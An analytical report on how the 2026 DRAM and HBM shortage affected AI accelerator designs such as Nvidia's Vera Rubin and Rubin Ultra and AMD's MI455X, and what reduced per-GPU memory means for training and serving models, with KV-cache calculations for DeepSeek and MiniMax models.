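In November 2025, Nvidia still planned to launch Rubin in the second half of 2026 (PYMNTS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results*). A year later, it announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped. The product brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), about 19% of the company's data-center revenue. Hyperscalers put the new racks into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Sales this large rule out a long delay, though Rubin could have slipped by several weeks and still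 launched within the six-month window.

According to Kovar, AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were already running their first Helios racks, which hold these chips. Su expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter.

### Why HBM4 was late

In January 2026, TrendForce reported that mass production of HBM4, the memory for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, had slipped to the end of the first quarter. It attributed the delay to higher specifications and changes in Nvidia's strategy. Before Nvidia buys HBM4 in volume, each memory maker must qualify its stacks by passing Nvidia's speed and reliability tests. In February, TrendForce's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026) forecast that all three makers would finish qualification by the second quarter, with Samsung first.

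The specification had risen in steps. In September 2025, TrendForce reported that Nvidia wanted each data connection, or pin, to carry 10 gigabits per second because AMD was preparing its Helios system. Nvidia then raised the requirement to more than 11. The industry standard is 8. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins, so a Rubin GPU's total bandwidth in terabytes per second is

8 stacks × 2,048 pins × speed per pin in gigabits per second ÷ 8,000.

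Bandwidth is 16.4 TB/s at 8 gigabits per second per pin and 22.5 TB/s at 11, slightly above Nvidia's original figure of 22 TB/s. The current figure of 19.2 TB/s works out to about 9.4 gigabits per second per pin, so Nvidia has settled for less than it reportedly asked for in September 2025.

The wafer shortage mattered more for how many HBM stacks Nvidia could get after qualification than for whether a design qualified. More wafers would have let memory makers produce more stacks, but wouldn't have made a design fast enough to pass. TrendForce noted in February that memory makers were already reconsidering how much capacity to give HBM, and that no single supplier could meet Rubin's needs.

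Some reported problems with Rubin had nothing to do with memory. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors* relays claims that Nvidia delayed production to change the GPU's heat spreader, the metal cover that carries heat away from the chip. Nvidia reportedly switched from a two-part design to a single piece because the original warped too much in high-volume production. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, and Vera Rubin still shipped within its official window.

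### Accelerators due in 2027 and 2028

Nvidia's Feynman is the only accelerator in the table with a 2028 date. Nvidia had already planned it for that year in March 2025, before the shortage began, so the date is not a postponement. Kerravala still gives 2028 after the November 2026 earnings call. In January 2026, AMD announced the MI500 for 2027. Mujtaba expects it in the second half of 2027, based on industry rumors.

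Rubin Ultra's release date is the most exposed to memory problems because the GPU needs HBM4E, which memory makers still have to qualify. According to a summary published by I-Connect007, TrendForce warned in August that the timing was uncertain, and Nvidia has responded by planning less HBM for each Rubin Ultra. That may help Nvidia keep to the 2027 date.

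## How has the shortage changed the design of AI chips?

The memory shortage has led Nvidia to put less memory in its current AI racks and to consider putting less in its next GPU. The evidence is strongest for Vera Rubin racks, where Nvidia has halved the CPU memory, according to TrendForce. Nvidia is also considering less HBM for Rubin Ultra, its main GPU for 2027, but hasn't announced a final design. Nvidia had reportedly already given up half of the planned memory for manufacturing reasons, so the shortage explains only part of that reduction. The shortage also explains little of the lower HBM speed that Nvidia published in October 2026, because memory makers had been struggling for months to reach the speed Nvidia wanted.

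### Rubin Ultra's original 1 TB design

When Nvidia added Rubin Ultra to its roadmap in 2025, it planned a single package with four compute dies (the large chips that do the calculations) and 16 stacks of HBM4E memory holding up to 1 TB in total. The ordinary Rubin has two compute dies and eight stacks. At its 2026 GTC conference, Nvidia showed a tray with four compute dies and 1 TB of HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

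Nvidia has reportedly abandoned the four-die package for its Rubin Ultra GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* cites a SemiAnalysis report that Nvidia switched to two compute dies and eight memory stacks because of "manufacturing execution concerns". The article adds that four large dies and 16 stacks would have been hard and expensive to cool.

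TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* gives a more specific reason, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's processors, mounts the compute dies and HBM stacks in one package. A package large enough for four compute dies reportedly bent in several directions under heat and mechanical stress, so the dies no longer made proper contact with the layer beneath them. According to Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design*, Nvidia would keep four dies on one circuit board instead of in one package.

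None of these reasons involves a lack of memory, but the change still affects the memory market because a package with eight stacks needs half as much HBM as one with 16.

### The smaller designs Nvidia is considering

TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (August 4, 2026) reported that Nvidia had planned from 2025 through the first half of 2026 to use 12-Hi HBM4E, but had then begun to consider a further reduction to 8-Hi HBM4E, 12-Hi HBM4 or 8-Hi HBM4.

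A few days later, The Information reported that Nvidia had been testing physical samples of Rubin Ultra. According to the summary of that report in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026), Nvidia had tested at least three versions in recent weeks, some with 192 GB or 256 GB of memory, less than the ordinary Rubin's 288 GB. Tom's Hardware notes that SemiAnalysis had already raised the possibility of a memory downgrade.

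The capacities support the claim that Rubin Ultra now has eight stacks. With eight stacks, a 192 GB version would have 24 GB per stack, which is exactly eight of the 3 GB dies used in today's HBM4. With 16 stacks, it would have only 12 GB per stack, or four dies, and TrendForce lists no stack that short among Nvidia's options.

| Rubin Ultra design | DRAM dies per package | Memory per package | Memory per compute die |
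|---|---|---|---|
| 4 compute dies, 16 stacks of 16-Hi HBM4E | 256 | 1,024 GB | 256 GB |
| 2 compute dies, 8 stacks of 12-Hi HBM4E | 96 | 384 GB | 192 GB |
| 2 compute dies, 8 stacks of 12-Hi HBM4 | 96 | 288 GB | 144 GB |
| 2 compute dies, 8 stacks of 8-Hi HBM4E | 64 | 256 GB | 128 GB |
| 2 compute dies, 8 stacks of 8-Hi HBM4 | 64 | 192 GB | 96 GB |

The table assumes 3 GB dies in HBM4 and 4 GB dies in HBM4E. The 4 GB figure is inferred from the original design, in which 1 TB across 16 stacks comes to 64 GB per stack, or sixteen 4 GB dies. It also fits the reported 256 GB sample.

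The 1 TB package has four compute dies and the 192 GB package has two, so comparing their total memory is misleading. Memory per package falls by 81%, but memory per compute die falls by 63%, from 256 GB to 96 GB. The ordinary Rubin has 288 GB per package, or 144 GB per compute die, so the smallest version of Rubin Ultra would have a third less memory by both measures.

Memory capacity falls from 1,024 GB to 192 GB overall, a factor of 5.3. Halving the package, which the reports attribute to manufacturing, reduces it to 512 GB. Going from 16-Hi to 12-Hi stacks reduces it to 384 GB. TrendForce dates the 12-Hi plan to 2025, before the alternatives it links to the shortage. Going from 12-Hi HBM4E to 8-Hi HBM4 then reduces capacity to 192 GB. The shortage could therefore explain the last reduction, but probably not the first two.

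A rack of the smallest version of Rubin Ultra could still hold more HBM than today's Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia plans to put at least 144 GPU packages in Kyber, the rack designed for Rubin Ultra, compared with 72 in the NVL72. At 192 GB each, 144 packages would hold 27.6 TB, a third more than the NVL72's 20.7 TB.

### How shorter stacks equip more GPUs

A GPU with eight 12-Hi stacks, which hold 12 DRAM dies each, needs 96 dies. With eight 8-Hi stacks it needs 64, so the same supply of dies is enough for 1.5 times as many GPUs.

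The real gain is slightly larger because shorter stacks fail less often. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, the same dies can supply about 1.56 times as many GPUs. Shorter stacks also make it easier to deliver power to the upper layers, which Patel and colleagues considered a bigger obstacle than bonding.

Putting less memory on each GPU lets the same number of memory dies supply more GPUs. For example, the 3 GB dies that give 10,000 GPUs 288 GB each could instead give 15,000 GPUs 192 GB each, for the same total of 2.88 million GB. The larger group has 50% more processors and, at the same connection speed, 50% more total bandwidth.

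Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said on December 1, 2026 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). At 576 HBM4 stacks per rack, 1,000 racks need 576,000 stacks, or about 6.9 million DRAM dies at 12 per stack. In 8-Hi stacks, the same dies would supply 1,500 racks.

Nvidia could build those extra racks only if memory were the input limiting total output. Producing 1.5 times as many GPUs also takes 1.5 times as many compute dies and 1.5 times the packaging capacity. It takes 1.5 times as many HBM base dies too, because each memory stack needs one regardless of its height.

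### Why a shorter stack can be just as fast

An HBM4 stack has the same 2,048 data connections to the processor whether it contains eight DRAM dies or twelve. The dies share these connections, so a taller stack holds more data but can't send it any faster.

Removing layers from each HBM stack is a better way to save memory than removing whole stacks, because it doesn't reduce bandwidth. Replacing eight 12-Hi stacks with eight 8-Hi stacks uses 33% fewer DRAM dies. Keeping the 12-Hi stacks but using only six of them saves 25% of the dies and reduces bandwidth by 25%. TrendForce expects Nvidia to remove layers if it reduces Rubin Ultra's HBM specification.

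The generation of HBM matters more for speed. TrendForce expects HBM4E to reach 14 to 16 gigabits per second per connection, and an improved HBM4 to reach 11 to 12. Eight stacks of the improved HBM4 would deliver 22.5 to 24.6 TB/s, compared with 28.7 to 32.8 TB/s for HBM4E if it keeps the same number of connections. The ordinary Rubin has 19.2 TB/s, so a 192 GB Rubin Ultra with the improved HBM4 could have 17% to 28% more bandwidth than Rubin, with a third less memory.

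TrendForce's forecast for improved HBM4 may be optimistic, however, since Rubin's connections run at only about 9.4 gigabits per second. The forecast depends on changes to the HBM4 design closing that gap within about a year.

Nvidia was already prioritizing speed over capacity before these reductions. SemiAnalysis noted that Rubin's planned bandwidth rose about 2.8 times from the preceding generation, while its capacity matched the GB300's. TrendForce says the main goal for Rubin Ultra is again faster connections, and the number of GPUs shipped is secondary. This makes 8-Hi HBM4E an attractive compromise for Nvidia because it uses fewer dies and keeps the higher speed.

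### Why Nvidia might choose less HBM

TrendForce gives two reasons for the change of plan. First, it expects the general DRAM shortage to limit how many wafers memory makers can devote to HBM in 2027. HBM output, measured in bits, should grow by 50% to 60% that year, but TrendForce thinks it will still fall short of demand. Second, it is uncertain when 12-Hi HBM4E will pass qualification and how many stacks will work once production begins.

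An 8-Hi HBM4E stack saves dies but still depends on HBM4E qualifying in time. A 12-Hi HBM4 stack avoids that risk but uses as many dies as the original plan. Nvidia's interest in 12-Hi HBM4 therefore suggests that it is worried about HBM4E being late, not only about wafer supply. HBM4E is harder to develop partly because customers can customize its base die. Tom's Hardware notes that Micron has partnered with TSMC to make these custom base dies.

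Cost is another motive for using shorter stacks. Wang (2026) reported on September 8, in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, that Nvidia was moving toward 8-Hi stacks because higher memory prices had made bandwidth per dollar more important. An 8-Hi stack has 1.5 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte as a 12-Hi stack of the same generation.

The price increases expected for 2027 are about the right size to explain such a decision. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cites analysts who expect HBM contract prices to rise by more than 50%, and a UBS forecast of about 79%. If the price per gigabyte rises 50%, 192 GB will cost what 288 GB costs now. If it rises 79%, 192 GB will cost about 19% more than 288 GB does now.

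Nvidia could probably afford the larger stacks, though. Fubon Research, cited in the same article, estimates that Nvidia could keep a gross margin of 75% to 80% by charging more for its systems, even if the HBM4 in Rubin costs nearly twice as much as HBM3E. At margins that high, Nvidia loses more from a GPU it can't build than from expensive memory. Limited supply is therefore a stronger motive than cost, although the two are hard to separate because scarcity drives up the price.

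Nvidia appears not to have confirmed any of these designs by early December 2026. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that the Kyber rack would slip to 2028, and Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact," without mentioning memory capacity. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, pointed out that Huang had not addressed the reported delay.

The decision may have stayed open through the autumn. In *Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux as Supply Tightens* (2026), TrendForce expected qualification results in the second half of 2026 to settle the specification, and 권 noted that Nvidia could keep adjusting the design until the launch. Nvidia has also agreed to develop several configurations of HBM4 and HBM4E with SK Hynix, as part of a $500 billion partnership with SK Hynix's parent group. Wang's September report, the latest detailed account of the HBM plan, points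 to 8-Hi stacks as the most likely choice but doesn't settle whether the GPU will have 192 GB or 256 GB.

### Half the CPU memory in Vera Rubin

The reduction in Vera Rubin's CPU memory is easier to attribute to the shortage. In June, TrendForce reported that the three large memory makers' early plans for 2027 would give Nvidia only about 60% of the low-power DRAM it needed, with little room for more. Nvidia responded by halving the capacity of its SOCAMM modules to 96 GB, which gives a rack 27.6 TB of CPU memory (reported as either 27 or 28 TB).

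Halving the memory per CPU more than makes up for the missing supply. If Nvidia needed 100 units of memory for 100 CPUs but could get only 60, using half a unit per CPU would let it equip 120, 20% more than planned. This fits TrendForce's statement that Nvidia wants to ship more modules in total, partly because it is also selling racks that contain only Vera CPUs.

Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* attributes the same change to cost. It reports that Nvidia wants to control the price of each rack, and that smaller modules could reduce it substantially. Nvidia probably welcomes the saving, but if it were acting on cost alone, it would be likely to buy less memory overall, and TrendForce says its total demand hasn't fallen. The headline's mention of HBM4 is misleading, since the article says the rack's HBM4 stays at 20.7 TB.

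Nvidia hasn't announced the smaller modules as a response to the shortage, but it has changed the Vera CPU's specification. HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) reports that in October the memory listed for each CPU went from 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X to "up to" 1.5 TB. Nvidia can now sell racks with half the memory without changing the stated maximum. The change is consistent with TrendForce's report but doesn't show how many racks have the smaller modules.

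CPU memory is also the easiest memory in the rack to reduce, because a server maker can fit smaller SOCAMM modules without changing the GPU package. HBM is permanently attached to the package, and Nvidia has to choose the stack height before packaging begins. Halving the CPU memory cuts the rack's total from about 75 TB to 48 TB and leaves the faster HBM unchanged.

### Slower HBM4 in Rubin

In October 2026, Nvidia lowered the bandwidth figures for GPUs already in production. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) described the change as a quiet edit to the specification sheet. The new figure of 19.2 TB/s per GPU is 13% below the original. The specified speed per connection fell from 10.75 to 9.375 gigabits per second, according to *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (ServerNews, 2026).

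Within days of the change, an Nvidia representative said that the earlier numbers were preliminary targets and that the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). Nvidia also said that independent benchmarks of Vera Rubin had already used production speeds, so their results remain valid.

The evidence points to a problem with memory speed rather than supply. SemiAnalysis predicted months in advance that the memory makers' difficulties would limit the first GPUs to about 20 TB/s, close to the final bandwidth. A DRAM shortage would normally reduce the number or size of the memory stacks, but each GPU in the NVL72 still has 288 GB.

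Nvidia also reduced the bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between GPUs, from 3.6 TB/s to 3 TB/s per GPU. NVLink contains no DRAM, so the memory shortage can't explain that change. Power may have contributed to both reductions, since faster signaling uses more electricity and produces more heat, but there is no direct evidence for this.

The shortage could still have indirectly influenced Nvidia's choice of a lower speed. The lower requirement lets Nvidia use memory stacks that would have failed at 10.75 gigabits per second but work at 9.375, which is more attractive when suppliers can't easily replace rejected stacks. This explanation is plausible, but neither Nvidia nor SemiAnalysis has given it.

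ServerNews reports that the HBM4 bandwidth of the HGX Rubin NVL8, a smaller system with eight GPUs, fell 26%, from 176 TB/s to 130 TB/s, and that its capacity fell from 2.3 TB to 2 TB. But TecStudio says that Nvidia left HBM4 capacity at 288 GB per GPU, which would give 2.3 TB for eight.

These GPUs may have less memory because they use seven HBM stacks instead of eight. Seven stacks of 36 GB hold 252 GB, so eight GPUs would have about 2 TB. At the new connection speed, their combined memory bandwidth would be 134 TB/s, close to the published figure. Using seven stacks would let Nvidia sell packages in which one stack doesn't work, and would also require an eighth less HBM. Nvidia hasn't said that it does this, and the lower capacity could have another cause.

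### Rubin CPX and the move to HBM4

Nvidia has reportedly done the opposite with the Rubin CPX, its chip for processing long prompts, by giving it more expensive memory. The original version had 128 GB of GDDR7 and 2 TB/s of bandwidth, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*. Schilling reports in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* that the chip will now use HBM4 and arrive in early 2027.

A shortage of GDDR7 would explain this better than a general shortage of DRAM wafers, since Morgan Stanley expects graphics memory to stay scarce for longer than other types. A general wafer shortage is a poor explanation because HBM needs at least three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. If GDDR7 needs about as much silicon per gigabyte as DDR5, 128 GB of HBM4 would use at least as much silicon as 384 GB of GDDR7.

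The effect on wafer use depends on how much HBM4 the new version of the CPX has. If HBM4 takes three times as much silicon per gigabyte as GDDR7, about 43 GB of it takes as much as the original 128 GB of GDDR7. A single 36 GB stack would use less silicon than that and, at Rubin's current connection speed, deliver 2.4 TB/s, more than all of the original GDDR7, but it would hold far less data. Nvidia may also want a faster chip that can do more than process prompts. Without a confirmed capacity or an explanation from Nvidia, the CPX is weak evidence that the shortage caused a redesign.

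### AMD and the hyperscalers' own chips

AMD's MI455X has 432 GB of HBM4, 1.5 times as much as Rubin. AMD previewed that capacity in June 2025, before the shortage began, so the design wasn't a response to it. With 36 GB stacks, the MI455X needs 12 stacks, which contain 144 DRAM dies. A Rubin needs 96 dies, and a Rubin Ultra with 8-Hi stacks would need 64, less than half as many as the MI455X.

AMD and Nvidia have reached similar bandwidth in different ways. AMD specifies 19.6 TB/s for the MI455X, slightly more than Rubin's final 19.2 TB/s. With 12 memory stacks, AMD needs only about 6.4 gigabits per second from each connection, well below the industry standard of 8, while Nvidia needs almost 9.4 with eight stacks. AMD's approach makes the memory easier to qualify and lets each GPU hold larger models, but it also uses more of the scarce memory per GPU, so the shortage hurts AMD's design more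 if both companies face the same limit on DRAM dies. AMD doesn't appear to have reduced the MI455X's memory in response.

TrendForce reported in August that several cloud companies were considering less HBM for the next generation of accelerators they design themselves, but it didn't name the companies or give capacities. Cloud companies and server makers had already reduced the amount of DDR5 in their servers in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce.

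Some designers of custom AI chips are also considering low-power DRAM (LPDDR). TrendForce attributes their interest to its energy efficiency and data speeds. Intel has chosen LPDDR for its data-center GPU. LPDDR doesn't need HBM's stacking or vertical wiring, so companies that use it in their chips don't have to compete for HBM production capacity. But phone makers also need LPDDR, as does Nvidia for its CPUs, and Nvidia's allocation for 2027 was already 40% short.

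## What does less memory per chip mean for training and running AI models?

A GPU with less memory but the same bandwidth can hold fewer long conversations at once, though it can often generate text almost as fast. Cutting memory from 288 GB to 192 GB, the smallest size Nvidia has reportedly tested for Rubin Ultra, reduces the space for conversations by at least a third, and by more if the model's weights fill much of the memory. Developers can recover far more space by changing how models store earlier tokens, and several did so in 2026. Most of these changes require a new or retrained model, and some move data to CPU memory or flash, which also cost money.

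### What fills an accelerator's memory

When a model answers users, its weights take up the same amount of HBM however many people use it, while the KV cache grows with every token of every conversation.

Training a model needs much more memory per weight than running it. For each weight, the GPU calculates a gradient, which measures how changing the weight would affect the model's errors. The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, also keeps running averages of past gradients. In a common setup with an optimizer called Adam, each weight needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages.

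V4.1-Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2026, has 552 billion weights in its main network. Training it at 16 bytes per weight would take 8.8 TB. A 72-GPU rack with 288 GB per GPU would then have 11.9 TB left, while one with 192 GB per GPU would have 5.0 TB, 58% less. Most of the remaining memory goes to activations, the intermediate results that the GPU keeps until it has calculated the gradients.

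Developers can reduce the memory that activations take up by processing fewer tokens at a time, or by discarding activations and recalculating them when needed. Recalculating all of them adds about a third to the computation. Large training runs also divide the weights, gradients and optimizer state among many racks. Over ten racks, the 8.8 TB comes to 0.9 TB per rack, and the smaller GPUs have 35% less room for activations, compared with 58% less on a single rack.

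A different optimizer can save memory too. DeepSeek trained the lookup tables in its V4.1-Flash model, which hold another 196 billion weights, with a method that keeps one average per weight instead of Adam's two (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). If each average takes 4 bytes, that saves about 0.8 TB.

Training with reinforcement learning also involves generating text, because the model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Patel and colleagues note that a huge part of this work is inference, meaning running the model. Inference needs a KV cache, so a GPU with less memory can work on fewer long attempts at once.

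### Calculating the size of the KV cache

A language model consists of a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention compares the current token with earlier ones. The cache holds a key for each earlier token, which the model uses to judge the token's relevance, and a value, which carries the information to pass on. Each layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. For ordinary attention, the cache in bytes is

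2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 in the formula counts the key and the value, and the head size is how many numbers each contains. *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), a blog post by the software company three.dev, applies the formula to Llama 1 65B, a model Meta released in 2023. The model has 80 layers and 64 heads, with 128 numbers per key or value and 2 bytes per number, so each token takes about 2.5 MB.

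Most newer models use less because several heads share one set of keys and values. MiniMax-M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, is an example with ordinary attention. SemiAnalysis dates its release to February 12, 2026, and gives its maximum length as 196,608 tokens. According to Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, models in this series have 62 layers, with eight key-value heads in each. If the head size is the usual 128 and each number takes 2 bytes, one token needs

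2 × 62 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 253,952 bytes.

A conversation of the maximum length then needs 49.9 GB.

### How many long conversations fit in a rack

M2.5 has 229.9 billion weights, which take about 230 GB at one byte each. An operator can spread one copy of the model over all 72 GPUs, or run several copies on smaller groups.

| GPUs per copy of M2.5 | Full-length conversations at 288 GB per GPU (20.7 TB) | At 192 GB per GPU (13.8 TB) | Reduction |
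|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 410 | 272 | 34% |
| 8 | 369 | 234 | 37% |
| 2 | 216 | 108 | 50% |
| 1 | 72 | 0 | 100% |

These are upper limits, since the GPUs also need working space. With one copy per rack, the weights take up such a small share of the memory that the number of conversations falls in about the same proportion as the memory. With a copy on every pair of GPUs, the weights take up 60% of the smaller memory, and the number of conversations halves. A single 192 GB GPU can't hold the model.

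### Why generation can stay fast

Capacity determines what fits in memory, while bandwidth limits speed. For each token, the GPU reads the weights it needs and, with ordinary attention, the conversation's whole cache, so

time per token ≥ bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth.

M2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, about 9.8 billion here. In a short conversation, a GPU with Rubin's bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s has to read about 9.8 GB to generate each token. This takes 0.5 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 1,960 tokens per second. In a full-length conversation, it has to read 59.7 GB per token, and the limit drops to about 320 tokens per second. Some systems exceed this limit by having a small model guess several tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass.

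A GPU usually serves many conversations together, so it can read the weights once for all of them, but it has to read each conversation's cache separately. With total bandwidth *B*, weights *W* and *N* conversations that each have a cache of size *C*, the total number of tokens per second is at most

*B* ÷ (*W*/*N* + *C*).

For one copy of M2.5 on a whole rack, *B* is 1,382 TB/s. The limit is about 27,400 tokens per second with 410 full-length conversations and 27,200 with 272, which is less than 1% lower. Each user of the smaller rack could get faster answers, up to 100 tokens per second instead of 67, because fewer conversations share the bandwidth.

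The smaller rack has less room for the caches of conversations that are waiting, for example while an agent runs a program or a person reads an answer. If the operator deletes one of these caches, the GPU has to process the conversation's whole text again when it resumes.

Memory capacity affects speed more when conversations are short and each copy of the model has few GPUs. With 10,000-token conversations and a copy of M2.5 on every two GPUs, reducing the memory to 192 GB lowers the limit on speed by roughly 30%, because fewer conversations share each read of the weights. Nvidia's preference to cut capacity rather than bandwidth therefore suits long conversations better than short ones.

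### Ways to manage with less memory

An operator can spread the model over more GPUs. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, shows when this becomes necessary. V4.1-Flash takes up about 511 GB. It failed to start on two AMD MI300X GPUs with 192 GB each, even with the lookup tables in CPU memory, because the GPUs were 13.5 GiB short before storing any conversation. The same setup works on two GPUs with 256 GB each, another size Nvidia has reportedly tested for Rubin Ultra, while four of the 192 GB GPUs are needed. Spreading a model out ties up more GPUs per copy, and the speed of the links between them matters more because they constantly exchange results.

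Storing numbers at lower precision saves both memory capacity and bandwidth. In DeepSeek's 4-bit format, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, so each number takes 4.5 bits. M2.5's weights would shrink from 230 GB to 129 GB, and an 8-bit cache would halve the memory needed for each full-length conversation to 25 GB. A 192 GB GPU, too small for the original weights, could then hold the model and two such conversations.

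Storing the cache in fewer bits adds rounding error, which can make answers worse. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with this rounding so that the model could adapt to it, and kept the cache for the most recent tokens at 8 bits because it was more sensitive to rounding.

Compressed attention reduces how much data the model stores in its cache for each token. three.dev calculated the size of the cache for a million tokens in several models, including older ones that couldn't read that much text.

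| Model | Main change | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B (2023) | None: every head has its own keys and values | 2.5 TB |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | Groups of heads share keys and values | 320 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | All heads share one compressed entry | 68.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 8-bit cache | 46.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | Several tokens share one entry | 3.4 GB |
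| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | Layers share entries, mostly in 4-bit form | 0.89 GB |

Much of this reduction came before the shortage, so scarce memory can't have been the only motive. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the model merges the keys and values of several neighboring tokens into one entry that serves as both key and value. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the resulting cache at roughly 2% of the size it would be in a conventional design with eight key-value heads and 2-byte numbers. Merging can lose detail, so the model also keeps uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens.

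Sparse attention reads only the parts of the cache that seem relevant to the current token. This mainly saves bandwidth and computation. The operator still has to store the whole cache, because any part may become relevant later. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) compared this method with ordinary attention in a model with 109 billion weights. At a million tokens, the sparse version used 28.4 times less attention computation per token. Generation ran 7.6 times as fast on Nvidia's H800 GPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *minimax m3*. The sparse model matched the ordinary one on most benchmarks but was worse at finding information in long texts.

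Because sparse attention leaves most of the cache unread at each step, operators can keep the unread part outside HBM. *HiSparse* (2026) describes a system that stores the full cache outside the GPU's memory and reserves a fixed amount of HBM for each conversation's most recently used entries. This doesn't change which entries the model uses or what it outputs, but the model may have to wait when it needs an entry that isn't in HBM. The system reduces these waits by fetching entries while earlier layers are still calculating. *SAC* (2026) applies a similar idea to memory outside the server, connected through the CXL standard.

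MiniMax uses this approach in M4, released in December 2026. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that M4 keeps frequently used cache data in the accelerator's memory and moves much of the rest to SSDs, which use flash. MiniMax hasn't yet released the weights, so outsiders can't check how much HBM this saves.

A smaller cache is faster to move. An SSD that reads 14 GB per second needs 3.6 seconds to load the cache for a full-length M2.5 conversation, but less than a tenth of a second for a million-token conversation in V4.1-Flash.

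CPU memory is faster than flash, but Nvidia has reportedly halved the amount in Vera Rubin racks. Halving the original 54 TB cuts the number of full-length M2.5 conversations it can hold from about 1,080 to 540. That loss is almost four times the 138 conversations a rack would lose if HBM per GPU fell from 288 GB to 192 GB. CPU memory does need less silicon per gigabyte than HBM. At Micron's ratio of three to one, moving V4.1-Flash's 197 GB of lookup tables from HBM to CPU memory reduces the silicon they occupy by two thirds. But DeepSeek kept the tables on the GPUs while generating text for reinforcement learning, partly to avoid running out of CPU memory.

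### Did DeepSeek cut HBM needs to a quarter?

DeepSeek (2026) announced that V4.1-Flash's KV cache needs a quarter of the HBM and an eighth of the SSD storage. *記憶體太貴逼AI業者省著用！DeepSeek把HBM需求砍至1/4 產業掀起「省記憶體革命」* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese financial magazine 理財周刊, reported more broadly that the model needs 25% as much HBM as the previous model. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, also mentions a quarter of the HBM.

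The paper puts the long-range cache at 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. This figure follows from the model's design. Only four of its 40 layers create long-range entries, and the other layers either reuse them or look only at recent tokens. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token, so the average is 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 numbers in DeepSeek's 4-bit format, which take 288 bytes including the scales. Another 68 bytes hold a short key that the model uses to find relevant entries. The total is

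2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes.

By this calculation, a rack with 288 GB per GPU could hold about 21,700 conversations of a million tokens alongside the model's weights, and a rack with 192 GB per GPU could hold about 14,300. That is still a loss of about a third, but the 192 GB rack could hold far more text than the 288 GB rack could with M2.5.

Actual savings depend on the software. vLLM reports room for about 20 million tokens on four Nvidia H200s with 38.5 GiB of cache memory each, or at least 2,070 bytes per token. That is more than twice DeepSeek's figure. vLLM's settings for Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs use an 8-bit cache. If the H200 setup does too, the 8-bit format would explain much of the difference.

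V4.1-Flash needs more memory for its weights than V4-Flash but less for its cache. Its main network has 552 billion weights, up from 284 billion. If both models use about the same number of bytes per weight, the new one needs roughly 150 GB more for its weights, even with the lookup tables in CPU memory. It saves about 2.5 GB of cache per million tokens, so it uses less HBM overall only when the GPUs hold more than about 60 million tokens at once. A busy rack can easily hold that many but a small server may not, so the press reports are wrong about the model as a whole.

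In DeepSeek's tests before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash scored 74.1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 68.3 for V4-Flash. On LongBench-V2, which tests long texts, it scored 45.2, about the same as V4-Flash's 44.7 and well below the 51.5 of the much larger V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash also has more weights and newer training data than V4-Flash, which could hide some loss in performance from its smaller, compressed cache.

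The eightfold saving in SSD storage has two sources. The long-range cache is a quarter of its former size, and DeepSeek no longer keeps the cache for recent tokens on SSDs, where it took up almost half the space. It now keeps that data for a few minutes in 10% of each machine's DRAM, and recalculates an approximation if the data is gone. Some of the SSD saving therefore comes from using DRAM instead.

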